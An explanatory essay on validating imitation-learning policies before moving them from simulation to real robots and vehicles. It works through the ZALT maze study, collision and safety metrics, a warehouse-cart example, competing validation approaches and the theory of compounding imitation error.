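# Moving imitation-learning results from simulation to real robots and vehicles: validation, constraints and monitoring

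## What a simulated imitation-learning result shows, and what a transfer changes

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a skill by copying recorded examples. Engineers use it for robot arms, mobile robots and driving software, usually when good performance is easier to demonstrate than to define with a formula. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs such a formula, called a reward, to score what the machine does, and often a long period of trial and error. Imitation learning can instead work from a fixed set of recordings.

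Researchers test many imitation-learning methods only in simulation, where trials cost little and crashes cause no damage. How much we can learn from such a result about a physical robot or vehicle depends on what the simulator includes and what the experimenters measured.

### Basic terms

The machine learns a *policy*, a function that takes its current observation (a camera image, sensor readings, often some memory of the recent past) and returns its next action. A *demonstration* is a recording of one attempt at a task, a sequence of observations each paired with the action the demonstrator took. The demonstrator may be a person steering the robot by remote control, or a planning program with a complete map of the simulated world.

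*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. It turns the recordings into a prediction problem: given this observation, which action did the demonstrator take? Where the machine has a short menu of possible actions, the policy assigns a probability to each, and training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

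Here N is the number of recorded observation–action pairs, sᵢ is an observation, aᵢ is the action the demonstrator took there, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. A pair adds about 0.11 to the sum if that probability is 90%, and about 2.3 if it is 10%. The sum depends only on these probabilities, so it penalizes a wrong prediction equally whether the wrong action would have ended in an empty corridor or against somebody's leg. Any caution in the policy therefore has to come from caution in the recordings.

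The *horizon* of a task is the number of decisions it takes from start to end, and a *rollout* is one complete run of a policy, simulated or real. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in use. It can come from changes in the environment, such as a moved shelf or different lighting. The policy can also cause it when a small error puts the machine slightly off any path the demonstrator took. The policy's next prediction is less reliable there, and over a long horizon the errors may grow.

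### A simulated result in full

*Zero-shot Imitation Learning by Latent Topology Mapping* (Jacobson and Xue, May 2026) illustrates what a result in this field consists of. It presents ZALT (Zero-shot Agents from Latent Topologies), a method for *behaviour composition*, which means joining separately learned pieces of behaviour to perform a task that no demonstration shows whole. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no practice on the new task before the test.

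The test environment is a computer-generated 3D maze with one barrel, four coloured keys, four locked doors and a coloured diamond behind each door. Every door needs its own pair of keys, and the agent can hold only one key at a time. A goal is an ordered pair of diamonds, such as green then red. The agent has to fetch the right keys, open the right doors and put the two diamonds into the barrel in that order. Twelve goals and three fixed starting positions make 36 tasks.

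At each step the agent takes one of six actions: move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right, pick up, or toggle, which applies a key to a door or drops a diamond into the barrel. A move covers one grid cell, a turn is exactly 90 degrees, and the layout never changes. The agent receives a small first-person picture and a record of the diamonds already in the barrel. The picture does not show what the agent is carrying, so the policy needs a memory. The run fails if the agent tries a wrong key or deposits a wrong diamond, and it also stops after 400 steps.

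A planning program produced the demonstrations by solving tasks on a simplified grid map and then executing the solutions in the 3D maze. Eighteen demonstrations succeed, one for each of 18 start–goal pairs. Another 120 contain a deliberate standard mistake on one of those 18 tasks, such as using a wrong key in a door, and expose the system to routes that lead nowhere. The remaining 18 pairs test the system on new tasks. Each of these "unseen" tasks combines a start and a goal that appear separately in the demonstrations, in a maze that the demonstrations already cover.

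ZALT first uses a network to compress each observation, along with recent history, into a code of 64 numbers. The network learns by predicting what each action will lead to, so two moments that look identical can get different codes if the agent picked up a different key beforehand. ZALT then groups nearly identical codes into clusters and looks for junctions, which Jacobson and Xue call *hubs*. A cluster is a hub if demonstrations enter it from at least two different clusters, leave it for at least two, or start or end there. A typical hub is a corridor crossing where several demonstrations meet.

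A *segment* is the stretch of a demonstration between one hub and the next. Each hub has its own policy, trained by behaviour cloning on the segments that start at that hub, and the policy takes the destination as an extra input. Training sometimes cuts a segment short or starts it up to three steps early, so that the policy tolerates small timing errors where segments meet. A separate network uses the hubs visited so far to estimate which hub is likely to come next.

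For a new task, ZALT searches for a sequence of hubs from start to goal. Adding a hub h′ to a route H of cost C changes the cost to max(C, −log P(h′ | H)) + η, where P is the estimated probability that h′ comes next and η is a small penalty per hop. The search therefore favors the route whose least likely hop has the highest probability, and it uses only hops that appear in a demonstration. The hub policies then run in turn, each issuing actions until the agent reaches the expected hub. If one recording leads from B through E to P, and another from A through E to H, ZALT can travel from B to H by switching from the first route to the second at E.

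ZALT completed ten of the 18 unseen tasks (55%). The best of four comparison methods, which combined reinforcement learning with a cloning term, completed one (6%), and the other three completed none. On the 18 tasks with a successful demonstration in the data, ZALT completed 13 and the best comparison method completed two. ZALT's plans for unseen tasks averaged about 33 segments and 281 steps.

This is a large effect within the maze, since every method trained on the same demonstrations. But ZALT still failed five tasks for which it had a complete recording of the solution, so novelty explains only part of the failures. Its runs also seem to have been roundabout. Jacobson and Xue describe the 400-step cap as almost double what the longest tasks need, which implies a little over 200 steps, yet unseen tasks took 281 on average. Detours do no harm in a simulated maze, but a robot would spend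 the extra steps moving among whatever was near it.

Jacobson and Xue make no claim about robots. They say they tested their method only in a controlled simulation and offer no control system for real-world use. In their broader impacts statement, they see no direct path from the system to harmful real-world use, but write that the same general capabilities could be misapplied in real autonomous systems "without appropriate task constraints, monitoring, or safety validation".

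### What the success rate leaves unmeasured

Success in this experiment means that the two requested diamonds reached the barrel in the right order before the step limit. Collisions are not counted, and the simulator would provide little information about them anyway. The maze runs on MiniWorld, a deliberately minimal simulator that *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes as "essentially 2.5D" because every room stands on one flat floor plan. Its creator called its collision detection trivial in the announcement, Pointers Gone Wild's *MiniWorld* (2019), since it only keeps agents from passing through walls. The project's page, Farama Foundation's *gym miniworld*, lists the physics as too basic for robot arms or manipulation. These choices are reasonable in a tool for studying decisions, but they mean an agent could drive into a wall on its way to the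 barrel and still score a full success.

Other simulators do register contact, and it is common in episodes counted as successes. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) re-ran six published navigation agents that follow spoken-style instructions through simulated buildings, with 1,839 episodes each. Depending on the agent, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes included at least one contact with an obstacle. The agent with the highest success rate also had the highest share of successes with contact. The median first contact came 32% to 46% of the way through the episode, well before the final approach to the goal.

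Part of the agents' success depended on a simulator setting. By default, an agent that hits a wall slides along it. When Pham and colleagues switched sliding off, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and the best agent dropped from 67.5% to 31.4%. Only three of the papers they surveyed state which setting they used. Their contact flag records that the simulator shortened a forward step, but it doesn't measure force, speed or damage. The scenes also contain no moving people, so it is unknown what fraction of the counted contacts would injure someone or break something.

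Success rates also don't measure forces or the quality of motion. In a simulated packing task in *RoboEval* (2025), two policies had success rates of 54% and 48%, with overlapping margins of error. One policy's gripper travelled 4.6 metres on average and the other's 1.7 metres. The gripper that travelled farther also had four times the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes and a fair indication of how roughly a machine moves. ZALT's agent jumps from cell to cell, so neither forces nor quality of motion can be measured for it. Success rates also leave out near misses. A rollout that clears a person by a hand's breadth scores the same as one that keeps two metres away. Telling them apart requires logging the distance, as Pham and colleagues did with a profile of each agent's clearance.

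Several robot-arm benchmarks from 2026 measure safety separately from task completion. *SafeStage* (2026) has the simplest scheme. It records whether each rollout reached the goal and whether it broke the safety condition, so the ordinary success rate is the sum of a safe-success rate and an unsafe-success rate. In *SafeManip* (2026), between 29% and 42% of the rollouts on one suite of simulated household tasks violated at least one safety property, depending on the policy, and some of those violations occurred in successful runs. *RoboPRO* (2026) reports collision rates of 0.09 to 0.15 even in uncluttered scenes, where the arm struck furniture or other objects belonging to the task. *SPECOLA* (2026) credits Kress-Gazit and colleagues with the criticism, which predates these benchmarks, that success rate alone conveys little about how a policy executes a task or how it fails.

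What a policy does once a task has gone wrong may matter most. In *SafeManip*, each safety-relevant situation was about 1.7 to 7 times as risky in failed runs as in successful ones. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks whether a policy could earn a good safety score by doing nothing. In 70 of its 81 combinations of policy and test suite, every failed run that counted as safe had involved contact with something, so inactivity did not explain the scores. ZALT's maze has no equivalent of a dangerous failure, because a wrong key ends the episode. Jacobson and Xue do not break down how the eight unseen tasks failed, though on hardware those would be the first runs to examine.

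### What changes on a physical machine

In MiniWorld, the default agent turns and moves by a small fixed interval (Farama Foundation, *Design and Customization*), and ZALT's version snaps each move to a grid. A physical machine sends a continuous command to its motors, and the resulting movement depends on the floor, the load and the tyres. A turn meant to be 90 degrees might come out at 88 or 93, and with no grid to correct it, the error is still there when the machine makes its next decision.

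On a real machine, sensor data is noisy and arrives late. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning-based robotics, that a robot's sensors report at different rates with different noise and delay, and that an image can reveal an object's shape while leaving its mass or friction uncertain. Nothing in the simulated maze moves until the program sends the next action, while in a real aisle the machine and the things around it keep moving as the policy computes. An action chosen from a camera image may therefore be wrong by the time the machine carries it out. As the machine wears over months, its wheels lose diameter, its brakes fade and its cameras drift out of calibration, so the same command produces a different movement than it did in testing.

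People are the largest addition in a transfer to the real world. ZALT's maze has no people in it, so its demonstrations include no examples of giving way. People also react to the machine by stepping aside or in front of it, and a fixed set of recordings made in an empty place cannot represent those reactions.

After a mistake, a simulator can be reset with a single instruction. Gao and colleagues stress that a real failure can damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its plan, and that each real attempt takes equipment time and often a person's attention. A machine that stops partway through a task could also block a fire exit, for example, until it recovers or someone moves it.

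Policies trained in a crude simulator can still transfer to the real world. MiniWorld supports *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulation at random during training so that a policy does not depend on its quirks. Pointers Gone Wild shows a small robot that learned in simulation to follow a red box and then ran in the real world. That task is short, though, and the robot can correct a wrong turn a moment later. It also does not have to remember which key it holds.

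### A warehouse cart

To calculate the difference in stakes, suppose that a company trains a self-driving warehouse cart by a method like ZALT. The cart carries goods between shelves and packing stations, in aisles where people also walk, and it has about the same horizon as ZALT's agent on unseen tasks.

| Property of the cart | Value |
|---|---|
| Learned segments in one errand | 33 |
| Decisions in one errand | about 280 |
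| Top speed | 2 metres per second |
| Surroundings | people nearby |
| Errands per day | 1,000 |
| Decisions per day | about 280,000 |

At top speed, the cart travels 20 centimetres for every tenth of a second between the camera image and the response of the brakes. At ZALT's success rate on unseen tasks, about 440 of the day's 1,000 errands would fail. No operator would accept that, but even a much better success rate would not answer the main safety question, which is whether the cart hits people. If it delivered the goods but struck a person on one errand in 10,000, it would hit someone every ten days on average, and those errands would still count as successes.

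Jacobson and Xue name three safeguards, each with a different role on such a cart. *Safety validation* means gathering evidence that the cart is acceptably safe in its *operating domain*, which is the stated set of places, speeds, people and other conditions it is meant to work in. A *task constraint* is a limit on what the cart may do, such as a lower top speed near people, and a separate component enforces it whatever the policy proposes. *Monitoring* means watching the policy as it runs for signs of failure and raising an alarm. It protects people only if a *fallback*, such as a controlled stop, can take over while there is still room to stop.

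## Five views on what would justify a transfer

Researchers who work only in simulation, as Jacobson and Xue do, can reasonably argue that they don't need to justify deployment if they make no claims about it. They can also argue that physical trials would be reckless this early, since a method that fails eight of 18 new tasks in a maze should not steer a loaded cart past people before its designers understand why it fails. Tangri and Calliess (2026) make a related point in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. A method that learns by trial and error has to enter harmful situations to learn to avoid them, which it can do without risk in a simulator but not on real equipment.

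This defence covers the researcher but not whoever uses the result next. Jacobson and Xue themselves count robotics among the fields where recording a demonstration of every task is too expensive, and they mention safer task learning as a possible benefit. If the company with the warehouse cart adopts the method, it has to decide what would justify the transfer. Researchers give five kinds of answer, which differ in where they would put the effort: the policy, the simulator, trials on the machine, safeguards around the policy, or the argument that joins the evidence together.

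### Improve the imitator

Some researchers attribute failures on real machines to the learning itself. They think a policy imitates badly once it leaves the recorded situations, so better imitation should reduce the failures. Their methods include broader data, different kinds of policy, and corrective demonstrations, in which an expert shows how to get back on course after a mistake. The traditional way to collect corrections is slow because it takes repeated rounds, and each round requires the half-trained policy to drive and the expert to label what it should have done in the situations it reached.

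Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, argue that these rounds are unnecessary. They study *compounding error*, the growth of small errors over a long horizon, in machines whose actions are continuous quantities such as speed or steering angle. They present two changes that "provably prevent compounding error without iterative expert feedback". In *action chunking*, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions from one observation and carries it out before taking another observation. In *noise injection*, small random disturbances act on the machine while the expert drives, so the recordings include recoveries. For the cart, that would mean slightly disturbing the steering while a person drives it round the warehouse.

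This approach is attractive because it removes a cause of failure. A cart that stays close to the demonstrated routes seldom needs an alarm or a speed limit to keep it safe.

The proofs assume *stability*, meaning that the effect of a disturbance fades with time. Noise injection requires the machine to be stable while the expert controls it. Chunking also requires the machine to be stable on its own, because the policy makes no corrections partway through a chunk. Zhang and colleagues point out that many robots have a low-level controller that provides this stability by holding a commanded position. A cart that receives target positions might therefore meet the second requirement, but one that receives only wheel speeds would not, because nothing corrects its heading during a chunk. If it starts two degrees off, it drifts about 3.5 centimetres sideways for every metre it travels.

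Zhang and colleagues concede that without either change, plain behaviour cloning can produce errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the machine and the expert both seem well behaved. They also measure success by closeness to the expert's path, so a policy that closely copied a careless driver would score well. Their analysis assumes that the policy receives the exact state of a system with no randomness, so it doesn't cover noisy cameras or unpredictable people.

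ZALT also belongs to this group, since it cuts long tasks into short segments to limit compounding error. Its planner uses only demonstrated links, so the demonstrations must already contain every piece of behaviour that a new task needs. Jacobson and Xue acknowledge this limit, but they consider a missing link better than a policy that goes beyond the demonstrated behaviour.

More data would fill such gaps, but a policy trained on it might still not learn caution. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety research on robot arms, warn that "broader capability data does not necessarily equate to safety data". A policy trained on a dataset that consists mostly of experts succeeding can learn from all of it and still not learn to stop, ask for clarification or recover.

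### Improve the simulator

Part of the case for simulation is scale. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and can repeat an experiment exactly, which physical robots cannot do. Simulation also allows tests that nobody would run on hardware. The cart's designers could simulate a child running out from behind a shelf ten thousand times, at a range of speeds and angles, and see what the policy does.

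Aljalbout and colleagues state plainly that "there are no perfect simulators", but they do not think that transfer requires one. They distinguish two quantities. The *sim-to-real gap*, which they call the reality gap, is the difference between the simulated world and the physical one. The *performance gap* is the difference that this makes to a particular policy π:

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

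J is the policy's average score in each world. Only the performance gap has to be small, and it can be small even in a flawed simulator if the policy is robust to the flaws.

Much then depends on what the score counts. Suppose an errand scores 1 if the cart delivers the goods without touching anyone and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the simulator is accurate except that simulated people always step aside in time, while the real cart hits someone in one errand in 10,000, the rate considered earlier. The performance gap is then 0.0001, too small for most tests to detect, even though it consists entirely of collisions with people. This kind of simulator error is plausible. Aljalbout and colleagues list human behaviour among the sources of the gap because simulated people usually follow preset motions with a few basic reactions, which a policy may learn to exploit.

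Other work replaces the hand-built simulator with a learned one. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a *video world model*, a network trained on robot recordings that generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the policy's chosen action. It tests *vision-language-action models*, large policies that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Such policies need many trials in varied places, and Jeon and colleagues argue that real trials cannot meet this need because each one requires a robot, a human supervisor, safety precautions and access to the site. Their model ranked eight policies in nearly the same order as a real-robot benchmark.

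Supporters of simulation accept that it can mislead. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the world model can make its rollouts unreliable, and they judge the model by how well it agrees with real trials. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can earn a high simulated score by exploiting the simulator's mistakes, and that transferring such a policy can endanger anyone nearby. Their case still depends on the simulator being accurate enough in the situations where harm occurs. Agreement between simulated and real trials on average scores, or on which policy is best, is only indirect evidence of that accuracy.

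### Test the machine

A trial on the real machine in a real aisle includes conditions the simulator's designers left out, even ones they never thought of, without anyone having to model them. For example, the battery may weaken towards the end of a shift, or a hurried worker may squeeze past on the wrong side.

In its strict form, this view accepts only trials of the new policy itself, in its operating domain. This form is best read as a limiting case, because the trials would mean running a policy that may be unsafe. Tangri and Calliess, who come close to the view, object to relying on "holdout trials of the very policy whose safety is in doubt". They also accept only real operating data as grounds for deployment, but they collect it with a *baseline policy* that already runs the machine safely. For the cart, the baseline might be an older control program that the warehouse has used for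 years.

Their method, Dejavu, reweights the baseline's recordings to estimate how the new policy would have fared. If the new policy is three times as likely as the baseline to take a recorded action, the costs that follow it count three times as much. The new policy can train in a simulator, but its simulated results don't count in the test. In their words, "Simulation quality does not affect the safety guarantee", though a poor simulator means the test needs more real data. They developed the method for reinforcement learning, but the reweighting would work the same way for an imitation policy that assigns probabilities to its actions.

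Dejavu cannot start without a safe baseline, and a company building its first cart may not have one. The baseline must also sometimes take the actions that the new policy would take. If the old program always brakes at a blind corner, its recordings contain no evidence about a new policy that keeps going. The company also cannot test the new policy on recordings it learned from, a restriction that matters particularly for imitation learning because the policy learns from recorded demonstrations. "Safe" here means that the average cost stays below a chosen limit. Whether this rules out striking people depends on how the costs and the limit are set.

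Any argument from real trials, strict or moderate, also assumes that future conditions will resemble those of the trials. This assumption can fail when, for example, a warehouse hires temporary staff for December, which changes the operating domain.

### Constrain and monitor

The policy does not have to be trusted if other components limit what the machine can do. Geiger and Straehle (2022) develop this idea at Bosch for imitation of human drivers in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*. They use a *safety filter*, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would break a constraint.

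Under their definition, an action is safe if, after taking it, the vehicle still has at least one way to avoid a collision, whatever the other road users do within an assumed range. For a sample of possible actions, the filter checks whether a fallback manoeuvre, such as emergency braking or a simple swerve, would still avoid a collision. It then uses a mathematical bound to extend the result to similar actions. If the policy proposes an action outside the safe set, the filter substitutes one inside it. By this rule, the cart could approach a blind corner only at a speed from which it could still stop for someone stepping out at the worst moment. The guarantee covers the worst case and holds however badly the policy imitates.

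This is the most direct answer to the company's problem, but it needs two things that a warehouse may not have. The first is a safe fallback. Geiger and Straehle cite earlier work on making any learned policy safe with a fallback controller, but add the proviso "given there is such a controller". Stopping is usually safe for a slow cart, but not where it would block a fire exit. The second is a sound model of how the machine responds, with limits on everything uncertain. If the floor is dustier than the model allows for and the cart takes longer to stop, the guarantee no longer applies.

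Geiger and Straehle also concede that the vehicle's performance still depends on how well the policy imitates. A filter added only after training can push the vehicle into situations from which the policy never learned to recover. By their analysis, imitation error may then grow with the square of the horizon, whereas training with the filter in place keeps the growth linear.

A filter enforces only the limits that someone has specified. A *runtime monitor* is meant to catch other failures from signs such as unfamiliar camera images or erratic actions, if those signs appear early enough for the fallback to work. Kim and colleagues add that a monitor calibrated for one task, robot and set of sensors may no longer be valid when any of them changes, and that an alarm may justify stopping without indicating what to do next.

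### Build a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its advocates think that every other approach answers part of the question and that the mistakes happen when someone treats a part as the whole. Kim and colleagues make this argument for robot arms, and they sort the evidence by how far it reaches:

| Kind of evidence | What it supports | Where it stops |
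|---|---|---|
| Formal | A proof of safety within an explicit model | Outside the model's assumptions |
| Statistical | A bound on the probability of failure | Outside the assumptions and the conditions that the data represent |
| Empirical | Safe behaviour observed in particular tests | At rare cases and untested situations |

The evidence also differs in what it covers, which may be a plan, a complete run, an alarm or the force of a contact. Kim and colleagues conclude that "safety evidence is not interchangeable across layers". A proof that the cart's planned route avoids closed aisles is not evidence of the cart's braking distance. A low collision rate in simulation does not show that the monitor would have raised an alarm in time.

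They would therefore make the sim-to-real gap part of the safety argument. A policy might keep its success rate on hardware and still exceed a force limit or trigger its safeguards too late, so the success rate alone would not show that the safety claims still hold. They look to methods that assurance engineers already use, including the UL 4600 standard for autonomous systems and the AMLAS process for machine-learning components. They also want the argument kept under review after deployment, with near misses recorded and the affected claims checked again when the robot, its sensors or its policy changes.

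A safety case produces no evidence of its own, so it is only as good as the proofs, simulations and trials that go into it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that current research on robot arms offers limited claims about separate layers, but not yet an end-to-end argument. The approach also relies on people listing the hazards well enough to know which claims they need. If they miss a hazard, they won't look for evidence about it, and the case can still look complete.

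### Where the views part

Most of these researchers hold more than one view. Geiger and Straehle train the imitator and the filter together. Tangri and Calliess train in simulation and certify with real data. Aljalbout and colleagues want better simulators, but they also rely on policies robust enough to tolerate bad ones. Nearly everyone would agree that a cart is safer with a better policy, a better simulator, more trials and a working brake override.

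They disagree about how far each measure can be relied on without the others. Jeon and colleagues ask whether a simulator can substitute for real-world evaluation, while Tangri and Calliess give simulated results no role in certification. Geiger and Straehle offer a guarantee that does not depend on the policy's quality, but Kim and colleagues object that guarantees of this kind do not extend beyond the model. These disagreements involve six underlying questions, and there is evidence on each.

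| Question, put for the cart | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| Do small imitation errors stay small over about 280 decisions? | Whether better training can do most of the work |
| Do 33 segments that work separately stay safe when joined? | Whether the company can test the segments one at a time |
| Do simulated results predict what the real cart does, including rare harm? | How much testing can move off the hardware |
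| How many errands without an injury are enough? | Whether real trials alone are affordable |
| Which dangers can engineers express as enforceable limits? | Whether an unvalidated policy may run behind a filter |
| Does an alarm come while the cart still has room to stop? | Whether monitoring prevents injuries or only records them |

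## Whether small imitation errors stay small over a long task

The warehouse cart makes about 280 decisions per errand. If its policy picks the demonstrator's action 99.9% of the time, it makes at least one wrong decision in 24% of errands, because 0.999²⁸⁰ is about 0.76. The harm from a wrong decision depends on whether the cart then returns to the demonstrated route.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell worked out the worst case in 2010, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) used it as the starting point for a remedy. Suppose the policy picks a different action from the expert with average probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each decision incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Over a horizon of H decisions, the policy's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε.

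The argument is short. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation that the expert might meet. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate at that step. After the mistake, we know nothing about how the policy behaves. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most H. The rates ε₁ to ε_H average ε, so they add up to Hε, and

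extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ · H = H · Hε = H²ε

With ε = 0.001 and H = 280, the bound is 78.4 wrong decisions per errand. The cart would reach that figure only if all its errors fell on the first decision, so that 28% of errands went wrong there and stayed wrong. If the error rate is the same at every step and the cart never recovers, the average is about 36. If no mistake led to others, the average would be Hε, or 0.28.

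Quadratic growth occurs in some problems. Ross and colleagues quote an exact formula by Kääriäinen for a task in which each prediction depends on the one before it. For these values of ε and H, the formula gives about 33 mistakes.

### Corrections in the learner's own situations

The remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects demonstrations where the policy actually ends up:

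1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recordings.
2. That policy performs the task, and the system records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken there.
4. The new labels join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

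In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions, so that a poor policy does not fill the data with situations a better policy would never reach.

DAgger's guarantee replaces H²ε with uHε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate in situations like those the policies reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If an expert could always recover the cart at an added cost of no more than five bad decisions, u would be 5 and the main term would be 1.4. In a building where a mistake can be irreversible, such as one with a loading dock the cart could drive off, u can be as large as H, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain cloning.

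Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a steering error can send the vehicle off a floating track. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never did after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right next to one.

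The game put the vehicle back on the track after every fall. A company running the same rounds with a loaded cart would need an empty aisle and someone ready to brake.

### Discrete actions

The quadratic bound seemed to show that plain cloning is inherently worse than DAgger on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is not true in general. They analyse cloning with the *log loss*, the quantity L(θ) that behaviour cloning minimizes when the machine has a short menu of actions. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost is at most of the order of

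R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies that training chooses among, and R is the largest possible total cost of a run. The horizon does not appear. If an errand simply succeeds or fails, R is 1 however long it is. If every decision can cost 1, R equals H and the growth is linear, which matches DAgger under good conditions.

The reasoning is about whole errands rather than single decisions. If a candidate policy would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction δ of errands, each demonstration has probability δ of revealing this, so the candidate matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. A longer errand offers more chances to go wrong, but each demonstration of it also shows more of the expert's decisions. With a million candidates, about 1,700 demonstrations are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, every candidate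 that departs from the expert in more than 1% of errands, whether each errand takes 28 decisions or 280.

This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who hold the error rate per decision fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed, and the error rate per decision then falls as the task gets longer. A cart with ε = 0.001 still makes a mistake in 24% of its errands.

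A warehouse may not meet the conditions for this result. The candidate policies must include the expert's own, so the expert cannot have relied on anything that the cart does not sense. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, because quadratic growth returns if each step has a separate policy. ZALT falls between these cases, since each hub has its own policy and log|Π| adds up across the hubs. If the expert's choices are partly random, as a person's tend to be, quadratic growth is also unavoidable in some tasks that score every decision.

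Ruling out rare harm in this way also takes many demonstrations. In the example with a million candidates, limiting departures to one errand in 10,000 would take about 170,000 demonstrations. Most departures would be harmless, but the theory does not distinguish them from the harmful ones.

### Continuous actions

The discrete theory relies on the policy being able to take exactly the expert's action. This is possible with six actions to choose from, but a policy that outputs a steering angle practically never matches the expert exactly. If the expert steers 3.00 degrees and the policy steers 3.01, that counts as a mistake under the theory, and such mistakes will occur at nearly every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a gently varying function to within about 1/n from n perfect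 samples and still have a 100% expected rate of failing to match it exactly. Rounding the angles to a short list of values makes the actions discrete again, but the paper's results imply that the rounding error can itself compound.

Their main theorem concerns machines that seem harmless. The effect of a disturbance fades exponentially, both when nobody controls the machine and when the expert does. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that the action changes gradually as the situation changes. Even so, there are tasks in which a learner can match the demonstrations to within a small error ε, while any simple policy has an execution error of at least a constant times

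min(1.05ᴴ · ε, 1/(M·L²))

L measures how steeply the policy's action changes with the situation, and M measures how sharply that slope changes. The factor 1.05ᴴ doubles about every 14 decisions and reaches roughly 860,000 at H = 280, so on a task as long as the cart's errand, the second term would usually cap the error well before the end. The 1.05 comes from the construction in the proof and is not an estimate for any real robot.

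The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert. Suppose that the demonstrations only ever show motion along an aisle and never a sideways error. The recordings from the two machines are then identical, so the learner cannot tell which machine it has. Copying the expert along the aisle leaves one number free in a simple policy, the sideways correction a. For one version of the construction, each decision multiplies a sideways error by

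- 1.5 + a on machine 1
- −0.875 + a on machine 2

For the error to shrink, the multiplier must lie between −1 and 1. That range is 2 wide, but the two machines' multipliers are always 2.375 apart, so no choice of a works for both. With the best compromise, the error still grows by about 19% per decision, so a 1 mm error becomes about 31 mm after 20 decisions. Each expert removes a sideways error in one step by using the right correction for its own machine (−1.5 for machine 1 and 0.875 for machine 2). Using machine 1's correction on machine 2 would more than double the error at every decision.

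Making no sideways correction also fails. Machine 1 is stable without control only because its sideways and forward motions are coupled, and the command copied from the expert cancels that coupling. The initial error comes from another part of the task, where the expert's action is such a complicated function that no finite set of demonstrations can determine it exactly.

A "simple" policy here is a smooth one that uses only the current state, with any randomness the same in every state. The theorem covers every method that learns such a policy from the expert's recordings alone, even if the method knows the costs. There are several ways out:

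- **Spread-out data.** If the recordings cover the neighbourhood of the route and the expert keeps the machine stable, plain cloning avoids exponential growth. Its error grows at most in proportion to H.
- **Known dynamics.** A learner that knows how the machine responds can discard every policy that would make it unstable.
- **More complex policies.** A policy with memory can work out from the machine's first response which machine it is controlling. Another option is to alternate between two corrections, one of which cancels the error, though the wrong one enlarges it first. Chunked policies can also escape.

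If the machine is unstable without control, expert demonstrations alone may not be enough to keep errors small, however complex the policy. The error can then double at every decision until it reaches a cap. However, the theorem behind this result applies only to machines whose state has enough dimensions, at least 51 for a horizon of 280. A cart's state has about five, covering position, heading and speed, so the theorem as stated does not apply to it.

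Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a system built like the one in their proof. During training, the plain cloning policy's prediction error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in execution rose. An engineer who watched only the prediction error would have thought the policy was improving.

### Action chunking

Zhang and colleagues explain that action chunking helps because it interrupts feedback. In the two-machine example, the policy reacts to each deviation and makes it worse. While a chunk runs, the policy does not react, and a stable machine reduces the deviation by itself. Suppose that the machine loses 10% of a deviation per step, and that the policy's reaction at the start of the next chunk multiplies what remains by five. With chunks of 16 actions, the deviation still shrinks overall, because 5 × 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.93. Zhang and colleagues prove that with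 long enough chunks, the total error stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The machine has to execute the chunk, because predicting 16 actions and using only the first restores the feedback.

The experiments fit this account. On a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while training the policy to predict further ahead had a smaller and less lasting effect. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without a stabilizing controller, chunking performed very badly. Noise injection worked there, and needed only a single round of data collection to perform about as well as DAgger. The recordings have to store the action the expert intended, not the disturbed one, and should include some undisturbed runs. Some of the disturbances were around 0.4 on a scale from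 −1 to 1, which is too large to use safely on a loaded cart near people.

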